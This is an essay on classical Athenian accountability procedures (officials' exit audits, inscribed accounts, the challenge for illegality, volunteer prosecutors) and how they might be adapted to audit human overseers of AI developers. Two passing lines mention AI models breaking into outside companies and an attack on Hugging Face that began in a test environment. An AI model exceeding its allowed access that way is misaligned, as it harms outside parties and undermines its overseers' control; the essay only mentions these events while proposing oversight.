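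If the examiner considered the charge proved, he passed a private case to the judges for that tribe and a public one to the thesmothetae. If the thesmothetae also accepted the charge, the official went before a court again, and that court's decision was final. The examiner and the thesmothetae therefore both had to accept a public complaint about conduct before any juror heard it, while a charge about money went straight to the jury.

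Historians still argue about what an examiner could do alone. Faraguna reports in *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* that Piérart thought examiners condemned officials themselves and sent only the larger penalties to a court. Scafuro thinks they set the penalty but a court always heard the case. Faraguna adds that in the fifth century the examiners seem to have dealt with the money as well, before the auditors took over that work.

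Complainants had only three days to come forward, but Athens was small and they had usually known of the wrong for months. The short deadline also limited how long an official was exposed to threats. In a speech by Antiphon from 419/8 BC, the speaker says that Philocrates had blackmailed outgoing officials when they presented their accounts. This may be slander, since the speaker was defending himself against a charge that Philocrates had brought. Still, the open call for accusers meant that anyone with a damaging story could demand money to keep quiet.

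### What held an official in place

Aeschines says that an outgoing official who had not yet passed his audit could not leave the country, consecrate his property to a god, make a votive offering, dispose of his estate by will, or be adopted into another family. Adoption was barred, the Perseus translator explains, because a man who moved into a poorer family might leave the city less to seize. Aeschines adds that there were many other prohibitions and that the lawgiver in effect held the man's property as a pledge.

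These restrictions on travel and property helped the city collect the tenfold penalty. A treasurer who had stolen 1,000 drachmas would owe 10,000, which the city could collect only if he still owned that much and was still in Attica. The restrictions did not help when an official was too poor to pay, but they stopped a rich one from signing his property over to others to avoid paying.

Another rule protected jurors from being swayed by public praise. Athens rewarded good officials with a gold crown and a public vote of thanks, but a law forbade anyone to crown a man before his audit. Aeschines complained, in the Perseus text, that proposers got round the law by adding a clause that the official would receive his crown after he had passed. He thought this did just as much damage, since jurors already knew that the people had praised the man they were judging. The clause was common, and Gwatkin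 cites six inscriptions from between 343/2 and 328/7 BC that include it. Ctesiphon, whom Aeschines was prosecuting, had left out even this clause when he proposed a crown for Demosthenes.

### Accounts on stone

Athens instructed several boards to carve their end-of-year accounts on stone. Costouros translates part of the account for building the Parthenon in 434 BC. The commissioners began with 1,470 drachmas and foreign gold coins left from the previous year, 70 from Lampsacus and 27 and a sixth from Cyzicus. They received 25,000 drachmas from the treasurers of Athena and about 2,700 from selling gold and ivory. They paid about 2,200 drachmas to the men who quarried and loaded the marble and 16,200 to the sculptors of the pediments. At the end of the year they still had all the gold coins.

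A citizen could compare the opening balance with the previous year's closing balance, but could not tell whether the sculptors had earned their money or whether the commissioners had paid too much for marble.

Costouros treats inscribed accounts like the Parthenon's as the auditors' reports. The Oxford thesis *Accounts and accountability in classical Athens* attributes them to the officials themselves. That fits the Parthenon account better, because it lists income and payments and contains no verdict.

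Scholars have also doubted whether anybody used the inscriptions. The historian J. K. Davies argued that the stones served to affirm the principles of Athenian administration and had little to do with holding anyone to account. Litigants hardly ever cited them, and the details were barely legible. Faraguna disagrees, and the best evidence for his view is the series of navy lists that the overseers of the dockyards inscribed between 377/6 and 323/2 BC.

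Each year's overseers passed the ships and gear to their successors and listed everything. The lists also include ships that no longer existed. One has a section on seven damaged or lost warships. A court had acquitted the trierarchs of four and accepted that a storm had destroyed two more, and somebody had apparently paid compensation for the seventh. These entries were no use for counting the fleet, but they recorded how each loss had ended in court, so an overseer facing an audit could use them to explain where a ship had gone.

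Some entries were false. One stone records that a board of overseers and its secretary still owed gear that they had listed as in the dockyards but had never handed over. A treasurer named Euthymachus had collected equipment from trierarchs and entered it on the stone without bringing it in. In both cases later overseers recorded the discrepancy. A new board would answer for whatever it accepted from the old one, so it had a strong reason to check that the gear was there.

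A handover could also leave two boards blaming each other. On Delos, where Athens ran the sanctuary of Apollo, a board was building a new temple in the 340s. Its secretary, Philistides, seems to have been accused at his audit of taking property that the previous board claimed to have passed to him. He apparently persuaded a court that someone else was the thief, possibly one of his accusers, and the court fined that man 1,000 drachmas. The inscription is badly broken and Faraguna calls the reconstruction highly speculative, but this kind of quarrel is familiar. Without a list that both boards had agreed on at the handover, a court could only compare their stories.

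### Nicomachus, who did not leave

The audit began when an official left office, so an official who stayed could put it off. In Lysias's *Against Nicomachus* (1930, translated by W. R. M. Lamb), the prosecutor accuses Nicomachus, the transcriber of the city's laws, of doing this. He says that Athens gave Nicomachus four months to copy out the laws of Solon and that Nicomachus took six years. He also says that Nicomachus added and deleted laws for payment during that time, that opposing litigants produced contradictory laws they had both got from him, and that he refused to hand the laws over when magistrates fined him and brought him to court.

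Nicomachus later received a second commission and had worked on it for four years when the case came to trial. The speaker says that thirty days would have been enough. He says that other men gave an account in each of the Council's periods of duty, and that only Nicomachus had held office without an audit. He also blames Nicomachus for adding six talents' worth of sacrifices to the calendar, which left the city unable to afford three talents' worth of traditional ones.

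The defence speech does not survive, and the prosecutor had reasons to exaggerate. Carawan, in *The Case against Nikomachos and the Amnesty*, dates the speech to 399 BC and notes that it revives accusations from before the reconciliation of 403, including the charge that Nicomachus had produced a law to help condemn the politician Cleophon. Sorting out contradictory laws may really have taken years. But the jurors could work out how long the two commissions had lasted, so the speaker is unlikely to have invented their length. Nobody seems to have examined Nicomachus's work during either commission.

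The case of Nicomachus is relevant to AI overseers because many of them have no fixed departure date. A company director can be re-elected repeatedly, and a private auditor can keep a client for a decade. AI overseers should therefore be audited on fixed dates, whether or not they are leaving. Nicomachus also controlled the only authoritative copy of his work, so his refusal to hand it over was effective. An AI overseer's records should go to an independent archive as they are created.

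### The treasurers who died too soon

Nicomachus escaped judgment for years, but a board of treasurers may have died because they were judged too quickly. The story comes from Antiphon's speech *On the Murder of Herodes*. In the 450s or 440s, the Athenians accused the *Hellenotamiai*, the ten treasurers who managed the money Athens collected from its allies, of embezzling some of it. They condemned all ten and executed nine. The tenth, Sosias, was already in the hands of the prison officials when it became clear how the money had gone missing, and the people released him. Antiphon's speaker says the other nine had done nothing wrong.

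Antiphon never explains what had happened to the money, though retellings often say that the theft turned out to be an accounting mistake. The historian Stephen Todd, whom Faraguna quotes, suggests that somebody else might have stolen it or that the confused presentation of the accounts might have hidden it, and he warns that the whole story may be apocryphal. No other ancient writer mentions the story, and the speaker was on trial for his life, so he had a strong reason to remind jurors that a hasty verdict could kill an innocent man.

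Faraguna doubts that the charge against the treasurers was only about money, because the usual penalty for embezzlement was a fine. He thinks the accusers probably raised the charge at the audit and then pursued it as an impeachment, perhaps for treason. If so, the treasurers lost an ordinary audit's main protection, which was that the city could refund a fine.

Even if Antiphon's story is partly invented, he expected jurors to find it believable. An exit audit of an AI overseer will often begin with a gap in the record, such as a missing test result or an unexplained approval. A gap can have several causes, so the auditors should establish the cause before anyone imposes a penalty.

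### What the audit of an AI overseer would examine

An exit audit would need four sets of records.

- **Decisions.** The auditors would need every approval, refusal and delay, with the overseer's vote and written reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down their criteria for success before they see the results. An overseer could do the same by recording in advance which findings would lead to a refusal. The audit could then compare the decision with the overseer's own standard, which is much fairer than judging it by what happened later.
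- **Evidence.** The file should show which test results the overseer saw, which objections staff raised, and which requests for more information the developer refused.
- **Payments.** These include salary, fees, gifts, and shares in any developer, including shares that belong to close relatives. Like the Athenian who had handled no money, an overseer with nothing to report should sign a statement saying so.
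- **Later jobs.** An audit in the overseer's last month can find job offers and conversations, but not a job that starts a year afterwards. The auditors should look again after two years.

The auditors would concentrate on different records for each post. For a director or trustee, the most useful are likely to be votes and shareholdings. The head of a government institute may never have approved a release but can delay or soften a report, so the auditors should compare what the testers wrote with what the institute published. For a private auditor, they should compare the draft the client saw with the final version. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, with a record of what the company said and how the auditor responded. That record would show whether the corrections were about facts.

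Developers hold much of the evidence about an overseer's conduct. If an overseer approved a dangerous model, the auditors need to know both what the developer knew at the time and what it disclosed, because the overseer may have acted properly if the developer withheld a bad result. The access that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditing companies would also serve here. It covers release checklists, logs of staff concerns, meeting notes, compute records and interviews with employees. They suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality, and drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

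How much an audit can establish depends on how much access the auditors have. At the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, auditors spend months on the work, interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that it followed its release procedure. They can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, so an overseer and a developer who had agreed to hide something might well pass. The third level, with full access to the company's models and continuous monitoring, could uncover most concealment. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it might become feasible in early 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimated that a second-level audit would cost a million dollars or more, and the higher levels several million a year. Auditing one person's decisions should cost less than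 auditing a whole company.

Because the documents may not reveal collusion, complaints matter more here than they did in Athens. The people likeliest to know that an overseer ignored a warning are the employees who gave it, and some will speak only after they have changed jobs. The three days Athens allowed would be too short for them. Anthropic needed months to notice that its models had broken into outside companies, so a window of at least two years seems reasonable. Someone would have to screen the complaints, as the Athenian examiners did, or an overseer who had blocked a profitable model could face two years of harassment. Complainants should give their names to the screener, as they did in Athens, but the names should stay confidential unless a hearing follows, because a present-day employee has more to lose than an Athenian neighbour.

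The Athenian restrictions could carry over in a milder form. No government should forbid a former overseer to travel, but until the audit is complete it could withhold part of their pay and forbid them to sell or transfer shares in a developer. The equivalent of the ban on crowns would be a ban on bonuses, renewed terms and official tributes during the same period. If a minister praises a departing institute director as a great public servant, it becomes harder for anyone to report otherwise a month later.

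### When a fine deters

Suppose an Athenian treasurer steals 1,000 drachmas. He keeps the money even if the auditors catch him, but must then pay the tenfold penalty of 10,000. If they catch one thief in twenty, he gains 500 drachmas on average. If they catch one in ten, he breaks even, and if they catch one in five, he loses 1,000. Theft stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent, at least for a thief who has the 10,000 drachmas and cares only about money.

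AI overseers can gain far more than any fine is likely to cost them. Suppose an overseer stands to make $10 million in equity from approving a model, and the largest fine the law allows is $1 million. Even if auditors catch every offender, the overseer keeps $9 million after paying the fine, so the fine alone would not deter them. The table shows what other penalties would achieve against the same $10 million gain.

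| What a caught overseer pays | Detection rate above which cheating loses money |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | None |
| $10 million, the whole gain | None (breaks even at 100%) |
| $11 million, the gain plus the fine | 91% |
| $20 million, twice the gain | 50% |
| $100 million, ten times the gain | 10% |

The detection rate for bad decisions is probably far below 91 per cent. Suppose an overseer approves 30 models, three of them improperly, and the auditors re-examine six chosen at random. They have about an even chance of picking at least one of the three. If they recognise an improper approval only half the time, the chance of catching the overseer falls to about 27 per cent. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than $36 million. The auditors could improve their odds by reading every approval that staff had objected to instead of a random sample.

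A tenfold penalty would outweigh the expected gain from a $10 million bribe, but few overseers could pay $100 million. Someone who values a career may fear a professional ban more than a fine, though a ban is a weaker threat to someone with $10 million who no longer needs to work. A prison sentence would frighten almost anyone, but prosecutors would have to prove a corrupt motive.

Equity makes auditing overseers especially difficult. An Athenian treasurer who stole left a shortfall in the accounts, and the jury could fine him ten times the amount. An overseer who owns $50 million of an AI developer's shares gains $10 million if they rise by a fifth after a release, but no payment appears in any accounts. The overseer may also have believed the model was safe. An audit cannot separate honest approval from self-interested approval, so it makes more sense to remove the chance to profit beforehand.

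Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit. They note that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell their shares at short notice. When such people become overseers, they could agree to give any later rise in the shares' value to charity or the state. The auditors who review them when they leave office would then only have to check that they had kept the agreement.

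### Judgment that comes too late

An exit audit cannot undo the harm an overseer has allowed, and a longer term delays the audit. If a release board approves a dangerous model on the first day of a three-year term, the audit begins three years later.

The audit can still deter harm, since overseers know from their first day that someone will read the file. But this works only on people who realise they are doing something wrong. It will not deter an overseer who honestly misreads a test result, or one who expects the benefits of a release to silence any critics.

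Athens also checked officials' accounts during their terms, not only at the final audit. The Council drew ten accountants from its own members to do this in each of its ten periods of duty, so a thief might be caught while he still had most of the money. The city could also order checks without warning. Commanders of mercenaries could pad the payroll with men who did not exist, and Costouros writes that Athens sent inspectors to check the accounts on the spot.

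Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would track day-to-day changes to a system's settings. A favourable finding would lapse if the conditions it was based on changed.

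Checking overseers every six months would cut their longest wait for scrutiny from three years to six months, and a review after each major approval could cut it to a few weeks. The rule about lapsing would be at least as useful. If a developer loosened a model's safeguards after the board had approved it, the approval would expire unless the board renewed it. Overseers could no longer say that they had not approved the dangerous version.

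A later review still could not reverse some decisions. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, though it cannot undo harm already done. Once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. For such releases, a second panel should check the board's file before the approval takes effect. The panel would confirm that the board had seen the required evidence, that no member had an undisclosed stake, and that someone had answered the staff's objections in writing. It would not have to repeat the tests. This check might delay a release by two weeks, and it would not catch a danger that the tests had missed.

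Frequent checks also create a problem, because a reviewer who has approved a board's decisions every six months will be reluctant to conclude in the third year that they were improper. That would mean admitting to five or six mistakes. The Athenians drew accountants from the Council for the checks during the year and had a separate board of auditors for the final audit. An AI overseer's final auditors should likewise have taken no part in the interim reviews, and they should have the power to criticise those reviews.

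## Letting outsiders challenge a decision

An audit examines a decision after it has taken effect, when the harm may already be done. The Athenians could also block a decision before it took effect. A citizen who thought a proposal in the Assembly broke the law could swear to prosecute the man who made it, which suspended the proposal until a court ruled.

Athenian citizens could bring a challenge for illegality (*graphe paranomon*). The earliest securely dated case is from 415 BC, about a year after the last ostracism, and Hansen thinks the challenge replaced ostracism as a way of disciplining politicians. An ostracism could remove only one man a year, as Lyttkens and colleagues point out, and he had no formal chance to defend himself. Citizens could bring any number of challenges for illegality, and every defendant could speak.

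### From oath to verdict

Giannadaki (2014), in *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon*, sets out most of the procedure.

1. The challenger swore an oath (*hypomosia*) during the debate in the Council or the Assembly. He could also bring a charge after the Assembly had passed the decree.
2. He filed a written charge with the thesmothetai. He had to name the laws that the proposal contradicted and attach their texts.
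3. The oath suspended the proposal until the trial.
4. At least 501 jurors heard the case in a single day and voted by secret ballot. The prosecutor usually displayed the law beside the proposal so that they could compare the two.
5. If the jurors convicted, their verdict annulled the proposal. Both sides then spoke again, each suggesting a penalty, and the jurors chose.

The known fines for proposers run from 25 drachmas to ten talents, or 60,000 drachmas. A man who earned two drachmas a day would have needed about two weeks to earn the smaller sum and more than eighty years to earn the larger. A proposer convicted three times lost his citizen rights, including the right to enter the main square or a sanctuary. The city also punished a challenger who won less than a fifth of the votes.

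Giannadaki argues that a proposer was liable to punishment for only a year, though a court could still annul his decree after that. An ancient introduction to one of Demosthenes's speeches applies this rule to both laws and decrees. Carawan (2019), in *How the “Crown Case” Came to Trial and Why*, thinks that the limit covered only laws and that later writers were confused.

Giannadaki has the better evidence. In another speech by Demosthenes, an accuser recalls a decree of about 361 BC that alarmed Miltocythes, a rebel against the Thracian king Cotys, into giving up. Cotys then captured a sacred mountain and its treasure. The Athenians put one of their generals on trial for the disaster, but by then the time for prosecuting the decree's proposer had run out. That is hard to explain unless decrees had a time limit too.

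The challenger had to file his charge within the year, but the trial could come later, so a defendant could not escape punishment by getting his case postponed.

### Laws above decrees

A proposal can be illegal only if it conflicts with a higher rule. In the fifth century the Assembly made every kind of rule by the same vote, so a new decision could override an old one. After 403 BC the Athenians separated laws (*nomoi*), which were general and permanent, from decrees (*psephismata*), which dealt with a particular person or occasion or lasted for a limited time. They also made it law that no decree could have more authority than a law. From then on, the challenge for illegality applied only to decrees.

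The Athenians made laws much harder to change. According to Canevaro's *Athenian Constitutionalism*, the Assembly first voted on whether to allow proposals for new laws. If it agreed, volunteers published their drafts for a month. Anyone whose draft conflicted with an existing law first had to persuade a court to repeal that law, and the Assembly elected advocates to defend it. A separate body of lawmakers then voted on the new text. Hansen reconstructs parts of this sequence differently.

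A law that passed all these stages could still be challenged through a separate procedure against unsuitable laws (*graphe nomon me epitedeion theinai*). Translators often render *epitedeion* as "expedient", but Canevaro argues that it meant "fitting". A law was unsuitable if its proposer had skipped a step or left a contradictory law in force. Demosthenes compared a bad law to a false coin that makes people doubt all the others.

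Historians know of only six such cases. In one, Leptines had passed a law that abolished most exemptions from the expensive public duties of the rich. His original accuser died, and more than a year had passed by the time of the trial in 355/4 BC. Leptines could no longer be punished, so the court judged only his law.

The oligarchies of 411 and 404 BC both abolished the challenge for illegality. In 411, according to Thucydides, the conspirators first had the Assembly lift the ban on illegal proposals and threaten anyone who tried to prosecute one. Then they proposed the new regime. Aeschines later told a jury that the democracy had fallen because some people had abolished these suits. He was bringing such a suit himself and had a motive to praise them, but the conspirators' conduct supports him, because they evidently thought that a single objector could stop them.

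The oath was weaker against an angry crowd, which had forced the challenger to back down at the trial of the Arginusae generals.

### Thirty-five known cases

Historians know of 35 challenges to decrees between 403 and 322 BC. Hansen estimates that the courts judged about one a month, which Lyttkens and colleagues take to mean some 800 over the period. With about twenty politicians active at any time, each would have faced a challenge roughly every two years if only they were challenged.

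The estimate rests on Hansen's sense that 35 known cases are a lot, given how poor the sources are. The Assembly passed roughly 30,000 decrees in those years, and historians know the subject of 666, or about 2 per cent. If challenges had survived at the same rate, the 35 cases would imply about twenty a year. Hansen's estimate is lower, so it holds only if trials are better recorded than decrees. This is reasonable, because later scholars copied out famous court speeches. But the true number could easily be half or twice Hansen's estimate.

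Lyttkens and colleagues sort the decrees and the challenges by subject.

| Subject | Known decrees | Known challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and citizenship | 362 (54%) | 18 (51%) |
| War and foreign policy | 192 (29%) | 4 (11%) |
| Religion and festivals | 35 (5%) | 0 |
| Finance and public works | 17 (3%) | 5 (14%) |
| Other | 60 (9%) | 8 (23%) |

The table's two columns come from different kinds of evidence. About 70 per cent of the decrees survive on stone, and a man honoured by the city had good reason to want his decree carved. Nearly all the challenges are known from literature, and the scholars who copied the speeches may have preferred quarrels between famous men to disputes about grain or ships. So the table cannot reliably show how often each kind of decree ended up in court.

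Still, there are strikingly few challenges to war decrees. Part of the reason may be that suspending a war decree held up a fleet, and the challenger would have been blamed for any defeat that followed. Suspending the award of a gold crown harmed only the man due to receive it.

### The crown for Demosthenes

The best-known challenge was to a proposal to give Demosthenes a gold crown. In 337/6 BC he was one of the commissioners repairing the city walls. The city gave him ten talents to spend on the work, and he added 10,000 drachmas of his own. Ctesiphon proposed rewarding him with the crown and having a herald announce it in the theatre of Dionysus. The proposal praised Demosthenes for always saying and doing what was best for the people.

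Aeschines swore his oath in 336, before the Assembly could vote. He argued that the law forbade crowning an official before his audit, that the theatre was the wrong place for the announcement, and that the praise was false. The trial took place in the summer of 330. By then Alexander of Macedon had defeated the Persian king, and Demosthenes had long since passed those audits.

Historians disagree about why the case took six years to reach court. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, thinks that Aeschines, as the accuser, could choose when to act and waited until Persia's defeat had made Demosthenes's policy of resisting Macedon look like a failure. Carawan thinks instead that Demosthenes's supporters forced Aeschines to act. He thinks proposals from the Council lapsed after a year, so the supporters must have revived this one in 330 and brought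 it back to the Assembly. He points out that Aeschines complained in his speech about rigged procedure and said that prosecutors were being treated like defendants.

Harris replies that the one-year rule applied to the Council's own decrees, not to its proposals to the Assembly. He cites another honour for Demosthenes, which Hyperides proposed in 338. Diondas challenged it, the trial came about four years later, and the honour went ahead after Diondas lost. Harris's explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a revival of Ctesiphon's proposal, which no source mentions. On either account, one man's oath delayed the crown for six years.

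The jurors acquitted Ctesiphon. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens. According to *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens* (Yunis 1988), this is the only known case in which jurors acquitted a proposer who had plainly broken the law. Harris doubts that Ctesiphon broke it. Demosthenes argued that the ban covered only crowns for an official's conduct in office, and that Ctesiphon was rewarding a gift. Several other decrees and inscriptions follow the same reading. If Demosthenes was right about the law, the jurors could have admired him and still kept their oath.

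### What the trials were for

Hansen sees the challenge as a chance to think again. The Assembly settled several matters in half a day by a show of hands that nobody counted. A court usually spent much longer on a single question, heard two sides that had prepared, and decided by a counted secret ballot. Jurors also had to be over thirty, which excluded about a third of the citizens who could vote in the Assembly. A challenge therefore gave the decision to a smaller, older group in better conditions, rather than asking the same people to reconsider.

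Hansen also thinks that jurors could annul a decree simply because it was bad policy, but Yunis argues that a prosecutor had to show both that the decree broke a law and that it harmed the city. Prosecutors always made the legal argument first and treated it as a separate question. One speaker seems to say that courts took citizenship away from foreigners merely because they were unworthy of it, but he was attacking a woman he accused of living as a citizen illegally, and Yunis thinks he deliberately blurred the law. Yunis explains the surviving speeches better, although most of them are the work of the best speechwriters, and ordinary prosecutors may have been less careful.

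Lyttkens and colleagues argue that so many of the challenges concerned honours because few voters cared much whether a particular rich man got a crown. The verdict therefore mainly measured the popularity of the politicians on each side. If 51 per cent of the year's 6,000 jurors prefer politician A to politician B, a court of 501 drawn from them will side with A about 68 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, A will win about 99 per cent of the time. After a few trials both men would know who was stronger. B would then have little reason to propose anything that A might attack, so policy would change less abruptly.

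The most famous case does not fit this theory well. The trial over Demosthenes' crown was in large part a judgment on resistance to Macedon, which voters cared about a great deal. Aeschines, though an experienced politician, also badly overestimated his support, perhaps because he had been largely inactive for six years. Trials may well have shown politicians how much support they had, but Lyttkens and colleagues call this an unintended effect, so it does not explain why the Athenians valued the procedure.

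Lanni and Vermeule conclude that the challenge "collapsed into futility". They count it among the precautions that fail because the people who operate them have no incentive to use them as intended. Aeschines gives some support for this, reporting that the politician Aristophon used to boast of being acquitted 75 times. Even if the number was a joke, it suggests that Aristophon did not much fear the procedure. But a fine of ten talents could ruin a family, and two oligarchies thought the procedure worth abolishing. It may have become an ordinary weapon between politicians and still been useful in an emergency.

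Scholars also disagree about whether the challenge was judicial review, the power of a court to strike down decisions that conflict with a higher law. Canevaro says it was, because jurors swore to vote according to the laws and the prosecutor had to identify the laws that the decree contradicted. Politicians may have abused the procedure, but Canevaro distinguishes how people used an institution from what it was designed to do. Other scholars compare the courts to a second chamber of parliament, because the jurors were untrained citizens, much like the voters in the Assembly.

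Adriaan Lanni argued that prosecutors consistently presented the decree they were challenging as a threat to democratic lawmaking or the courts. On this view, summarised by Legal History Blog (2010), jurors protected the way the city made decisions more than any particular values. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg took up the question in an article for Cardozo Law Review's *Constitutionalism, Ancient and Modern*. In earlier work she had argued that the threat of punishment made existing laws more credible, because without it a simple majority could change them at any meeting. *Judicial Review by the People Themselves* (Carugati, Calvert and Weingast, 2023) combines these two ideas and describes a form of judicial review without expert judges.

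Judges in a challenge procedure for AI could ask whether a release broke a written rule or whether it was wise. An Athenian jury could consider both questions, but the first is much easier to settle quickly.

### A weakened rule and a dangerous release

Nathan Calvin's complaint that OpenAI seemed to have crossed its own threshold resembled an Athenian legal argument. Under a challenge procedure, he could have filed it with a panel, and the company would have had to stop the disputed work until the panel ruled.

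In Athenian terms, a developer's safety framework is a law and each release is a decree, but the developer writes both. A developer that loosens its framework in March and releases a model in April has not broken any rule, so a challenge to the release would fail. OpenAI publishes material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within thirty days, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect.

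AI overseers could adapt the Athenian method of changing laws. A developer would announce any loosening of its safety rules a month ahead, and the old rule would stay in force if someone challenged the change. A panel would appoint an advocate to defend the old rule, as the Assembly did for old laws, because people inside the company might not want the job. Changes that only tightened the safeguards could take effect at once.

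It should be easy for outsiders to bring this kind of challenge, because suspending a change places little burden on a company that can keep working under the rule it had already accepted. The burden is large only if the company needs the weaker rule to release a model, and that is when the change most needs examining.

Suspending a release is more expensive, so challengers should have to meet a higher standard. They could be required to cite the rule that the release would break and explain how. They would also need information before the release. Athenians heard a proposal read out before anyone voted on it, but the public often learns what a model can do on the day it comes out. If developers published their safety report two weeks before a release, challengers would have time to compare it with the framework.

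A release can be dangerous without breaking any written rule, especially when the developer wrote the rules. Employees are most likely to notice the danger, and they should be able to ask for a delay without citing a broken rule.

### Andy Hall's board

Andy Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design oversight of its platforms, proposed such a mechanism in January 2026. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can change it at any time, so Hall thinks it constrains the company no more than good intentions constrain a benevolent king.

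As a modest first step, Hall suggests that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members. A contract would guarantee them access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Hall also insists that the company must not be able to dismiss its enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. He expects critics to object that a cautious company would fall behind its rivals, and answers that Anthropic could make its promise conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind doing the same.

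The only task of Hall's board would be to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system, so a model that helped terrorists make a weapon might fall outside its mandate. The essay also does not say what happens if the review goes badly. The company could presumably release the model anyway on the ninety-first day, whereas an Athenian court that ruled against a decree annulled it. A delay still gives testers time and draws public attention, but a company that knows it can release the model in three months has less reason to fix the problem. The review should therefore end in a decision that binds the company.

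Hall leaves open how many employees would have to sign a petition. A majority would be a poor threshold because most staff will own shares when a release is in dispute. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, when many of them hoped to sell shares. Ten signatures from people who worked on the model or its safety tests might be enough, since a petition only starts a review. The signers' names should be given to the board but kept from managers.

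### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of enforcement by contract. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations.

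In 2021 the Board published 20 decisions and overruled Meta, which funds it, in 14 of them. That is encouraging for Hall's idea, but restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. Nobody has tested whether a board funded this way would block a product worth billions of dollars.

It also decided fewer than one in 50,000 of the more than a million appeals that users sent it that year, choosing cases that raised wider questions. A board on AI would have far fewer releases to consider, but it might receive thousands of complaints about each one and would need a similar power to choose its cases.

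Meta has kept more control on larger questions. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The Board upheld the suspension in May but objected that the company's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

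In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board had no power to delay the changes. Three months later it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily, but the new rules were already in force. Because the Board judges posts under rules that Meta can rewrite, the company could change the outcome of thousands of future cases without defying any ruling. An AI developer could get around a release board in the same way, by rewriting its safety framework, unless the board also had power over changes to that framework.

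### Ninety days and six years

Aeschines's challenge took six years to reach a court and Diondas's took about four, but AI companies release models months apart. In September 2026, the same month the British institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was already deciding whether to release a successor. A developer that released a model every four months would produce 18 of them in six years. Suspending a model for that long would amount to banning it, because it would be obsolete by the time of the trial.

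Even Hall's 90 days would be a serious loss for the developer if the challenge turned out to be mistaken. With a release every four months, a 90-day delay would take up about three quarters of a model's time as the developer's newest product, and a 30-day delay would take up a quarter. The developer could keep working on the next model, so its products would arrive later but no less often. It would still lose customers to any rival that did not face the same delay, which is the best argument for a rule that covers every leading developer.

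A panel could normally be required to decide within 30 days, but be allowed to extend the suspension to 90 if the developer withheld evidence or the panel found a serious danger that needed more tests. A company that wanted a quick ruling would have a reason to hand over its records on the first day. The panel should also control the timetable. In Athens, if Harris is right, the accuser could leave his oath in place and wait for a better political moment. If an AI challenger was not ready to argue the case by the panel's deadline, the suspension would lapse.

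The Oversight Board's experience suggests that a 30-day deadline is realistic for simple cases. In December 2023 it ruled on two videos from the Israel-Hamas war within about twelve days of announcing that it would hear them. A safety report of several hundred pages is much harder to judge than a two-minute video, so an AI panel would need permanent technical staff and access to the developer's test results before any challenge arrived.

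Blocking a public release would not always remove the danger. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, began inside one of OpenAI's own test environments. When a challenge concerns that kind of risk, the panel would also need the power to suspend internal use or testing. It should still let the company continue work that makes the model safer, because stopping engineers from repairing a flaw would prolong the risk.

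Athens also punished the man whose decree a court annulled. Proposers faced no audit for their advice, so the court challenge was also used to hold them accountable. AI overseers would face the audit, so a panel that overturned one of their approvals could leave questions of blame to the auditors. Overseers who don't risk a fine for every reversal can admit mistakes more easily, which matters when the panel has only 30 days to find out what went wrong. The audit would not cover an executive who hid a test result from the overseers, so the panel should be able to fine that person for the concealment.

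## Who brings the accusation

An oath could stop a decree only if some citizen was willing to swear it, and impeachments and complaints at the audit needed an accuser too. Athenian laws usually let *ho boulomenos*, "anyone who wishes", bring the accusation.

### Anyone who wished

Only the injured party could bring a private suit, but any adult male citizen with full rights could bring a public one, even if the offence had not affected him. Resident foreigners could bring some public cases. Women, slaves and men who owed money to the state could not prosecute.

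Ancient writers do not explain why Athens had no public prosecutors. A permanent prosecutor would have decided whose crimes reached a jury, and Athens was unlikely to trust one man with that power when it gave even market inspections to a board of ten. It did sometimes appoint prosecutors for a particular scandal. In 324/3 BC, the Assembly elected ten men to prosecute Demosthenes and others for taking money that Alexander's runaway treasurer, Harpalus, had brought to Athens.

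Volunteers had mixed motives. Lycurgus, who prosecuted a man for fleeing the city after a defeat, complained that people took a public-spirited accuser for a busybody. Many speakers admitted to a grudge instead. Apollodorus, a rich banker's son, asked a court to confiscate two slaves who, he said, belonged to a man in debt to the state. The law gave the accuser a share in such cases, three quarters on the usual reading. Apollodorus told the jurors he would give up his share because he wanted only revenge, evidently thinking they would respect that more than profit.

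Athenian politicians prosecuted each other because elections gave them few chances to compete. Lyttkens and colleagues quote Headlam's remark that "political prosecution was the recognised way of injuring an opponent." Generals and leading speakers were closely watched by rivals who had the skill and money to take them to court. A minor official whom nobody envied probably attracted much less attention.

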